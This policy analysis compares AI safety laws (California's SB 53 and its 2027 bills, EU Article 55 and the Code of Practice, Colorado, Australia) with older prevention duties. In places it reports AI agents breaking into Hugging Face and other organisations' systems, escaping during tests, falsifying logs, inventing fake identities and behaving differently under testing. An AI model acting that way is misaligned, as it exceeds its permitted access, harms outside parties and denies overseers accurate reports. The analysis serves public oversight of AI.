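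According to Forlini, OpenAI has since released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers. The documents it published with the models do not mention tiers. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with the law. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach. It says the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

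That answer is incomplete. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability at the highest level of danger in its Preparedness Framework, so it clearly did serious work on that risk. But the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face break-in had just made hard to ignore. Unless OpenAI published the missing assessments elsewhere, it seems not to have done what it promised in its own framework. A court would have to decide whether that is a violation, and only the attorney general can bring the case.

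Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. The company could also have avoided the accusation by never promising risk tiers.

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". White writes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Bonta's office is still monitoring developers' compliance.

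### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development.

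The proposal would only just close the gap that the break-in exposed. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition covers the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover agents taking over a public website, which Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents did in Germany in May. It also would not cover an attack on the developer's own systems, which can be an early sign of the same problem. Legislators should welcome the request without adopting OpenAI's definition.

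### The case for starting with disclosure

The think tank Brookings describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and gathering the evidence that later regulation will need, without halting the development of a valuable technology. A good argument for this order is Weil's warning that a legislature may require the wrong precautions if it doesn't know which ones work. Disclosure also places little burden on developers and lets outsiders compare their practices. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because OpenAI had published it.

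*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

However, a state cannot learn much from incidents that nobody has to report. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but as the state reads the law, the summary does not have to include the most informative incident of 2026. The state could fix this by requiring developers to report near misses confidentially, without imposing any new safety standard.

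Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires yearly advice on updating its definitions, but only those that determine which models and developers it covers. It doesn't require anyone to review the definition of a critical safety incident, the one that failed in July.

New York and Illinois have similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. With three states involved, the approach is harder for a single governor or attorney general to neglect. But each state will learn about near misses only if its definition of an incident includes them. Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote New York's first AI safety bill, thinks Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was a mistake and says governments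 should plan for an attack before it happens.

### The bills for 2027

On 7 December 2026 California legislators introduced several bills that would go well beyond disclosure. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53 and, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026), cover more companies and more of model development. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project are co-sponsors of the bill (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026).

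In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the bill as SB 53 with evaluators based inside the companies and "actual enforcement". He adds that it would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present level, and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. He strongly supports the bill if legislators fix some technical problems.

Evaluators inside the company would address the main weakness of the METR investigation, which was that OpenAI chose the 18 days METR saw. They would also be more likely to notice irregular activity before it became serious. But people who work alongside a company's staff every day can come to share its assumptions, as officials did in Japan's nuclear industry. The evaluators' value will depend on who appoints them, who pays them and whether they can report to the state without the developer's permission.

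Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is more drastic. It would require developers to publish monthly reports, checked by independent evaluators, on their models and on how they divide computing power between safety research and making AI more capable. It would also limit the computing power they could use to build AI that improves itself. The Office of Emergency Services could restrict the release of frontier models. Mowshowitz supports this bill too, but says that a year ago he would have worried that the state would apply such a law badly or too aggressively.

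SB 27 would regulate something a state can measure, unlike the risk of a catastrophe. But developers would have a strong incentive to relabel ordinary research as safety research, so the evaluators would have to check what the computers were doing, not only how the company classified the work.

A third bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium on self-improving AI, which KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as temporary. The Senate package also includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, similar to the requirement that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Other bills would extend developers' liability and add to SB 53's reporting duties.

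Bonta supports AB 1 and SB 27, and some OpenAI employees have spoken in favour of them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at Becker's press conference that basic precautions exist but that companies will not "risk falling behind" by taking them. His point supports a duty that binds all the leading developers at once. The legislature starts work on the bills in January 2027, and any that pass will go to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra.

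## Laws that require AI developers to reduce risk in the European Union and Colorado

The European Union already requires some of what California's bills for 2027 would require. Its AI Act makes developers of the most capable models reduce the dangers those models create, as well as write safety plans. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. Colorado enacted a comparable duty for AI developers to prevent discrimination in 2024, but repealed it before it took effect.

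### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". This means a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could seriously affect health, safety, security, rights or society across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

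According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a developer must:

- test its model with up-to-date methods, which include deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers;
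- protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

The duty to mitigate matters most because a developer that fully followed its own safety plan could still breach Article 55 if its precautions were inadequate. But the article doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so developers need more guidance, as Australian employers did on their duty to prevent harassment.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

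That guidance is in the safety and security chapter of a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts spent nine months drafting it, with comments from developers and campaigners. The Code is voluntary. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with Article 55, or try to persuade the Commission that they comply in some other way.

Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code, which sets out this process:

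1. **Write a framework.** The developer explains how it will assess and reduce risks. It must settle this plan at least two weeks before releasing the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. **Identify the risks.** It must always consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for other systemic risks and work out how each could lead to harm.
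3. **Test and estimate.** It tests what the model can do and tends to do, partly through open-ended tests that might reveal surprises. It then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be.
4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** It compares the results with measurable tiers of risk that it has defined in its framework, and leaves a safety margin for errors.
5. **Mitigate.** If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and, where necessary, restrict or withhold the model. It then repeats the assessment.
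6. **Report.** By the time it releases the model, it must send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision. The report includes test results and at least five random samples of the model's behaviour from each relevant test.
7. **Keep watching.** It monitors the model after release and updates the report, normally every six months for its most capable models.

The fourth step leaves developers the most discretion. Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards if it can break into at least five of ten test networks. Its new model breaks into four. Because tests often miss part of what a model can do, the developer adds two to the score as a safety margin and treats the model as dangerous. A competitor might set the limit at eight, add a margin of one, and release a model with the same test score without extra safeguards.

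Under SB 53, the competitor would probably avoid a fine as long as it followed its own rule. In Europe, the AI Office could object that the limit was not "appropriate", as the Code requires, and that the developer had therefore not mitigated the risk. The European approach is an improvement, but it depends on officials who can tell whether a limit is reasonable or merely suits the developer.

The AI Office doesn't have to approve a model before release, whereas an oil platform can't operate until the British regulator accepts its safety case. If the office considers that a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report on a model's safety up to 15 business days after release, as long as it has sent a shorter one, so millions of people could be using the model before an official reads the full report.

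The Code does better on near misses. If a near miss involving a developer's model or a similar one undermines the case for releasing the model, the developer has to reconsider its justification and update its report. The AI Office would then learn of many warning signs that California does not require anyone to report. Developers also have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that their model caused, even if nobody was hurt, and two days to report that their model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although the facts in it could still help someone who sues.

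The rules on outside testing have fewer loopholes than those in SB 53, but they still have some. Developers must normally give independent evaluators free access to a released model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they usually can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. However, a developer can avoid some of these obligations by showing that its model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed as safe.

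The Code also covers how a company is run. One way to comply is to put risk monitoring under an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. The Code also lists signs of a healthy culture, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. In October 2026 the European Commission published a guide to this part of the Code, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which includes a checklist for dividing up responsibilities. A checklist helps companies that want to comply, but it can also let a company create the right job titles without changing any decisions, much as Edelman found with American grievance procedures.

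### Who signed and who refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Meta still has to comply with Article 55 for any model it covers. Christoph explains that the Commission has promised to place more trust in companies that sign, while others can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. This gives companies a reason to sign, but a signature is weak evidence that a company is careful. The Commission would do better to base its trust on the quality of a developer's reports.

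### What the AI Office can do

Developers have had to obey Article 55 since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission now has four main powers.

| Power | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents, such as test results and safety reports |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Examine a model, with access to its source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts |
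| Measures (Article 93) | Order a developer to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Fines (Article 101) | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum fine for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. With annual turnover of $10 billion, the imaginary developer could face a fine of up to $300 million. If that fine were guaranteed, it would be more than the $125 million needed to make the developer run its safety programme. But if the Commission fined only one breach in four, the expected penalty would be $75 million, which is too little. The power to take a model off the market may therefore deter developers more, because they would lose the sales as well.

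Enforcement depends on enough skilled staff. The unit responsible had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code assumed that it would apply to five to 15 companies, which means two to seven officials per company. That is a far better ratio than Australia's harassment regulator has, but each company may release several models a year and employs many more specialists than the Commission.

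The drafters wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit, and a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The drafters also warned that the 10^25 threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They thought the quality of staff mattered as much as the number, and praised Britain's AI Security Institute for hiring technical staff quickly and paying them much more than government normally does.

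The AI Office can also call on outsiders. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. Whistleblowers can also use a confidential channel, which could be especially valuable because a developer's employees are often the only people who know that it skipped a test.

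The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its technology laws, did not change these powers. It mainly postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. According to the law firm Sorainen, those rules will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028. Christoph points out that the proposal also gave the AI Office more systems to supervise, including those that a developer builds on its own model. The Omnibus could therefore weaken enforcement of Article 55 by giving the same officials more work.

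### The first months of enforcement

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the companies. The Commission also asked more than 30 firms about copyright.

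The European Commission began by requesting information about five weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. California's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena five weeks after the Commission's requests. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

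*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic over a model that entered three outside organisations' systems. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and demanded more (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). This is early evidence that the power to compel answers makes a difference. The Commission does not appear to have announced a breach or a fine in either case.

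The European Commission may not be able to apply the EU's AI Act to tests like OpenAI's. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exclusion covers such tests. The Commission can reply that Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

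The two provisions are hard to reconcile. A court might decide that the Act covers a model only once it is on the market, and that its developer must then address any dangers remaining from development. On that reading, no part of Article 55 would apply to an unreleased model that escaped during a test. Whether Article 55 applied to the models that escaped could therefore depend on whether they were already on the market in Europe. Stan reports that one of them was OpenAI's flagship model.

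The exemption makes sense for a university laboratory building a small prototype but much less sense for a frontier developer, because some of the worst accidents could happen before release, when a company has switched off a model's safeguards to test it. If the courts read the exemption broadly, the EU should narrow it.

The reporting duty has had a mixed start. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the Act. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). If he is right, OpenAI's notice gave officials no more warning than the public had.

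### Whether developers meet the Code

Nobody outside the Commission can fully check whether developers follow the Code, because developers send their full frameworks and model reports only to the AI Office. They publish summaries only where necessary. No published assessment seems to compare a developer's conduct with each of the Code's final measures.

Outsiders can still check some of a developer's compliance with the Code. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke California law by releasing three models without placing them in risk tiers. The Code also relies on tiers, so if OpenAI never assigned them, it probably broke its commitments as a signatory too. But it may have assigned them in confidential reports to the AI Office.

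The Future of Life Institute's finding that four leading developers had weakened or dropped their promises to pause is more worrying. The Code lets a developer change its framework, but the developer must record how and why, keep its precautions at least state of the art, and withhold any model whose risks it considers unacceptable. It is hard to see how a company would keep that last commitment if it drops a promise to pause and replaces it with nothing equally strict.

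The AI Office could settle many of these doubts without revealing trade secrets by publishing a yearly table of which developers used outside evaluators, which sent their reports on time, and how often the office asked for corrections. Northern Ireland's regulator did something similar with employers' workforce figures.

### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 came closer than any other American law to applying an equality duty to AI developers. It covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education and health care. Their developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects people because of characteristics such as race, sex or disability.

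A developer also had to tell its customers what kind of data it had used to train the system, how it had tested the system for discrimination and what limits it knew the system had. South Wales Police could not get such details from the supplier of its facial recognition software. Employers, banks and other organisations that used these systems had their own duties, including yearly impact assessments.

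If a developer did what the Act specified, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care, unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, though someone whom a biased system rejected could still sue under ordinary discrimination law. The maximum penalty was $20,000 per violation, and each person affected could count as a separate violation. A hiring system that unlawfully screened out 5,000 applicants could therefore have cost its developer up to $100 million in penalties.

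The best argument for the Act is that people rarely know when software has discriminated against them. A woman who gets an automatic rejection can't see how the system ranked other applicants, so she has no reason to complain. The developer can check for discrimination in an afternoon by running the same applications through the system with only the names changed.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but said he was concerned about its effect on technology companies, and he objected that it regulated results regardless of intent. Regulating results was less of a departure than he suggested, because American employment law has long restricted neutral practices that exclude one group without a good reason. Businesses argued that the Act was vague and would be expensive for small firms. The Trump administration claimed that it might force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal results.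 The Act covered only unlawful differences, but a nervous developer might well have adjusted accurate predictions to avoid the risk of breaking it.

The presumption of reasonable care answered the complaint about vagueness by specifying what developers should do, but most of that was paperwork, which made the presumption the Act's main weakness. The attorney general could have challenged a developer that had perfect documents and a biased system, but would have needed staff to test the system. American judges' treatment of harassment policies suggests that, without such tests, courts would have accepted the documents.

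### Repeal and replacement

Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then repealed it on 14 May and passed a replacement, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026)). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift in focus from the technology to its results. The new law replaces the general duty of reasonable care with narrower obligations, such as meaningful human review of automated decisions.

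Human review helps someone who challenges a particular decision. It is a poor substitute for testing the system, because a reviewer who sees one application at a time can't tell when the software marks down thousands of similar people. The judges in *Bridges* made a similar point about police officers who checked facial recognition matches.

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, published draft rules in October. Business groups asked for more time to comply, and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted at least 12 months and an estimate of what the rules would cost. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. Weiser's department said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues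 that such a statement doesn't bind future decisions. This objection is reasonable, because Weiser leaves office in January and his successor can ignore the statement.

In April 2026, xAI filed a lawsuit challenging the 2024 Act. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended as a result. It is unclear how long the suspension will last or how it will affect the new law.

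Colorado therefore provides no evidence about whether a duty of care makes AI systems less discriminatory, but it does provide evidence about the politics of such a duty. The 2024 Act would have imposed visible costs on many kinds of businesses, while most of the people it protected would never have known that it had helped them. A duty that covers only a few frontier developers has fewer opponents, though they are much richer.

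### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, and the federal government has tried several ways to get rid of state rules on AI.

| Attempt | Effect on state laws | New duties on developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, 2025 | A ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws | None | The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 |
| Trump's executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits against states and threats to withhold some federal money | None | Signed |
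| House draft, June 2026 | A three-year ban on laws that target the development of AI models | Address and disclose catastrophic risks, with audits twice a year | Draft |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Federal law would override state AI laws | A duty of care, and a federal power to block unsafe models | Under negotiation |

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump's order relied on pressure, and it singled out Colorado's 2024 Act. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July 2026, after the Act was repealed, still cited it as an example of what was wrong with state laws.

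The House draft came from a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and trade unions and consumer groups objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Yet twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would be stricter than anything now in force in California.

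A draft House bill would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. SB 53 and California's bills for 2027 are clearly about development. Colorado's new law is mostly about how organisations use AI to make decisions, so the bill might not bar it.

The Senate draft offers a better exchange. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty of care backed by a federal power to block releases. This would go further than SB 1047 and, as written, further than EU law. Developers would also have one set of rules to follow across the country, which is reasonable to want.

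A single federal law could leave the federal government as the only enforcer. Compliance reviews of American federal contractors achieved much less after an unsympathetic administration took over the agency conducting them, and states could not step in if enforcement of a single federal AI law weakened in the same way. Congress could reduce that risk by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duty, as it already does with some consumer protection laws. It could also set a national minimum and let states require more. If Congress overrides state laws without creating a duty that somebody is willing to enforce, American developers will face little besides lawsuits after harm and European requirements for the models they sell there.

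## What separates duties that change conduct from duties that produce paperwork

The table below compares the main prevention duties in equality, safety and AI law, along with the American harassment defence. Evidence counts as strong if it comes from random assignment, moderate if it compares organisations affected by the duty with others, and weak if it has no comparison group.

| Duty | Holder | Standard | Enforceable before harm? | Strongest sanction or order | Outcome measured | Evidence |
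|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US contractor reviews, 1965–2025 | Federal contractors | Good-faith effort to meet hiring goals | Yes | Loss of contracts | Who held the jobs: large gains after 1970s reviews, none after 2000s audits | Moderate |
| Fair employment, Northern Ireland | Employers | Fair participation of both communities | Yes | Legally enforceable agreement | Religious mix of staff: larger gains at employers with agreements | Moderate |
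| Harassment defence, US | Employers | Reasonable care, as a defence | No | Damages | Women in management: better after manager training, mostly not after grievance procedures | Moderate |
| Equality duty, Great Britain | Public bodies | Due regard | Yes | Court overturns the decision | Benefits to protected groups in Scotland: shown for a third of outcomes | Weak |
| Harassment duty, Australia | Employers | Reasonable and proportionate measures | Yes, on reasonable suspicion | Court order, but no fine | Managers' accounts: a third of organisations made changes | Weak |
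| Harassment duty, Britain | Employers | All reasonable steps | Yes | Up to 25% more compensation | None yet | None |
| Offshore safety cases, Britain | Operators | Risk as low as reasonably practicable | Yes, before work starts | Ban on operating | Disasters: none as deadly as Piper Alpha since 1988 | Weak |
| Pollution planning, US states | Factories | Write a plan | Yes | Varied by state | Toxic releases: roughly 30% lower for six years | Moderate |
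| Random safety inspections, US | Employers in dangerous industries | Safety rules | Yes | Fines | Injuries: 4–9% fewer | Strong |
| SB 53, California | Frontier developers | Publish a framework and follow it | Yes | $1 million per violation | None yet | None |
| Article 55, EU | Frontier developers | Assess and mitigate systemic risk | Yes | 3% of turnover, or withdrawal of the model | None yet | None |

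Almost every duty in the table comes with the power to act before harm, so that power doesn't explain which duties worked. Neither does the size of the sanction. American contractors could lose their contracts in both 1975 and 2005, yet only the early reviews, which were more thorough than the later ones, opened jobs to excluded groups.

### Documents that nobody tests

Box-ticking is most common where an organisation can prove compliance by producing a document it wrote itself, and nobody checks the document against the conduct it describes. Affirmative action plans did little to change the make-up of contractors' staff unless a reviewer followed them up. Scottish authorities reported action on nearly all their equality outcomes but could seldom show that it had helped anyone. The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft cost millions of pounds and missed the fire risk.

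A written plan seems to change conduct if acting on it is profitable, as it was for many factories with pollution plans, or if someone competent can reject it, as the offshore regulator can. The plans required by California's SB 53 usually meet neither condition.

Vague questions also encourage paperwork. Northern Ireland's regulator asked employers how many Catholics and Protestants they employed, and the court in *Bridges* asked whether the police had tested their software for bias. An outsider could check the answer to either question. The due regard standard is rarely that specific.

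### Regulators without money or information

Under a few duties, like Portugal's, nobody has the power to punish a breach. More often the regulator has the power but lacks the money or information to use it. A 2010 Act in the Australian state of Victoria requires employers to take reasonable and proportionate measures against discrimination and sexual harassment. By 2023 the state's equality commission had carried out one investigation under this duty, according to Blackham's *Setting the Framework for Accountability for Algorithmic Discrimination at Work*.

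More money would close some of this gap, but it helps less if the regulator doesn't know where to look. California could have hired 50 more officials in May 2026 and still not heard about OpenAI's irregular activity, because the state did not require the company to report it.

Large fines can also fail to change conduct if companies treat them as a cost of doing business. Biometric Update's *Australia builds enforcement layer behind age assurance laws* reports that Australian fines have done little to deter Meta and other large social media companies.

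### Changes that organisations keep

Lasting gains seem to have come from routines that cost little to maintain. American firms kept a more diverse workforce after their federal contracts ended, probably because they had already paid for better ways of finding and judging applicants. In Northern Ireland, voluntary agreements worked best, and researchers partly credited senior managers who had come to believe in the reforms. These are inferences from a few cases.

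Some AI safety work should last for the same reason. Once a developer has built a secure test environment and automated tests, running them on the next model is relatively cheap, but delaying a release costs about as much the tenth time as the first. A few years of strict enforcement might therefore leave developers with better tests but no more willingness to act on bad results.

### Proposals to extend equality duties to algorithms

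Blackham's 2023 article proposes a prevention duty for algorithms used at work. One of her examples is a recruitment tool that Amazon trained on ten years of CVs, mostly from men. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" or the name of a women's college, and Amazon eventually scrapped it.

The claim that best fits such a tool is indirect discrimination, where a rule looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without a good reason. These claims are hard to win. In a sample of 108 Australian age discrimination cases, Blackham found that 17 raised indirect discrimination, but only one of the 12 successful cases was won on that ground. Claimants may need expensive statistics, and the employer usually holds the data.

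Under her proposal, employers would have to take proportionate action against discrimination and consult workers about the algorithms they use. They would also have to report:

- how each system works and what data went into training and testing it;
- what part people play in its decisions;
- how its results differ between groups, such as men and women.

Blackham would apply the duty to everyone in the supply chain, including developers, because otherwise a supplier can refuse to give an employer the details. She would also give equality regulators the powers of Victoria's commissioner for gender equality in the public sector, who can publicly name offenders, issue compliance notices and take cases to a tribunal.

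The requirement to report results by group is the best part of the proposal because it produces a figure that outsiders can check. A firm could meet most of the other reporting requirements without changing anything. A small employer that hires 12 people a year would learn almost nothing from its own figures, but a developer could combine the results of hundreds of customers, which is another reason to include developers.

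The Equal Rights Trust, an international equality organisation, has published principles on "equality by design". They call on governments and businesses to look for discriminatory effects while developing a system, and to be "proactive, pre-emptive, precautionary and participatory" in doing so. Fitzgerald, the Trust's director, argues that people exposed to discrimination can foresee such effects from their own experience, so they should take part at every stage of a system's life.

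The principles have no legal force of their own. In *Study on the impact of artificial intelligence systems*, written for the Council of Europe, Bartoletti and Xenidis (2023) would go further by making providers and users of AI legally responsible for taking reasonable steps to prevent discrimination. They also recommend mandatory equality assessments throughout a system's life and suggest that governments consider requiring users to publish statistics on the system's effects.

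Involving the people affected is a sensible way to address ordinary discrimination, which they already know from experience. It is less useful against catastrophes that nobody has lived through, but developers could still ask the organisations their agents might attack, such as software repositories and hospitals, which safeguards would help.

### Australia's digital duty of care

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, covering online services including social media, games, apps and AI chatbots, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The Act follows a review of online safety rules, which had focused on removing harmful material after people posted it.

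The first draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), set out a process like the one in British safety law:

1. At least once a year, and before any change that could create new risks, a service writes an assessment of the foreseeable harms, their likelihood and their severity.
2. It records what it will do about each risk, how well it expects the measure to work, and why.
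3. It takes whatever measures are reasonably practicable. The cost matters, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk.
4. If the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, asks for the assessment, the service must provide it within 30 days.
5. If the Commissioner reasonably believes that the service is breaching the duty, she can order it to take specific action. A court can fine it for the breach or for ignoring the order.

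The government revised the bill in October. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) describes the main requirement in the final version as "appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment", which sounds vaguer than the draft. But the government strengthened enforcement to get the bill through the Senate, agreeing with the Greens to raise the maximum fine from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue and to let users sue for damages. The Act therefore combines a duty to prevent harm with liability after harm.

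The second step in the draft addresses a common weakness of equality duties. Scottish authorities often promised to measure progress and then didn't. Under the draft, an Australian service would have to explain in advance why it expected a precaution to work. The explanation is useful only if somebody tests it. Carah, Weatherall and Angus (2026) argue that the duty's success will depend on whether outsiders can observe, evaluate and challenge what platforms do over time. The draft included a scheme to give approved researchers access to data.

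Law researcher Michael Davis, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), warned that the draft defined a safe environment too narrowly. For adults, it meant protection from a list of seriously harmful material and conduct, but not from harmful design. Davis expected platforms to focus on removing material instead of changing the systems that spread it. Removal counts are also easy to report, but they are a poor measure of how safe a platform is.

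The duty could help people like the families suing OpenAI, because the draft's list includes material that encourages suicide. It would probably do much less to prevent catastrophes. The draft dealt with online services and the harm they could cause in Australia, so a model that escaped during a developer's internal tests would probably fall outside it. The law may also not last, because the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

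Other governments are moving in a similar direction. In 2026 the European Commission brought ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act's stricter rules for very large services, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. In the United States, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that two Democrats published plans on the same day, one to make it easier to sue AI developers and the other to address catastrophic risks.

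### Whether the lessons apply to frontier developers

Unlike an equality regulator, a frontier AI regulator has so few companies to supervise that it can examine them all without waiting for a complaint. Developers also hold much of the knowledge that regulators need. Their computers record a great deal of what their models do, whereas harassment often leaves no record. These records aren't always accurate, however, as OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their logs. Developers also don't control everything. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) examines incidents like the Hugging Face break-in and assigns responsibility for preventing them to testing partners, operators and platforms as well as developers. It treats this separately from who is to blame or should pay. Legislators could do the same, for example by requiring testing partners to report escapes even if the developer would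 be liable for them.

A more serious problem is that catastrophes are rare, but regulators can count warning signs instead. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave internet access to agents built on two leading models. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the agents took unsanctioned actions, such as inventing fake identities, in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%).

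A regulator could run the same kind of test on every new model and publish the results. It would need many more runs, because a fall from ten incidents to five could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the true rate had halved from 8% to 4%, it would need about 550 runs of each model. Running software that many times would be feasible, and much easier than surveying 550 workplaces.

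Such a figure could still mislead. Models sometimes behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them, and a developer could train its model to pass the published test. The risk of disaster may also be high even when minor incidents are few, as it was on the Deepwater Horizon. The figure would therefore be more useful for identifying careless developers than for proving that a developer is safe.

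Models also change faster than most regulators work. American contractors updated their plans once a year, but a frontier developer may release several models in that time. A nine-month review could end with a verdict on a model that nobody uses any more. Regulators could instead examine how a developer makes decisions, since that changes more slowly than its models. But they might then mostly read descriptions of procedures, which is how box-ticking usually starts. They would also have to check some actual decisions, such as what the developer did after its three most worrying test results of the year.

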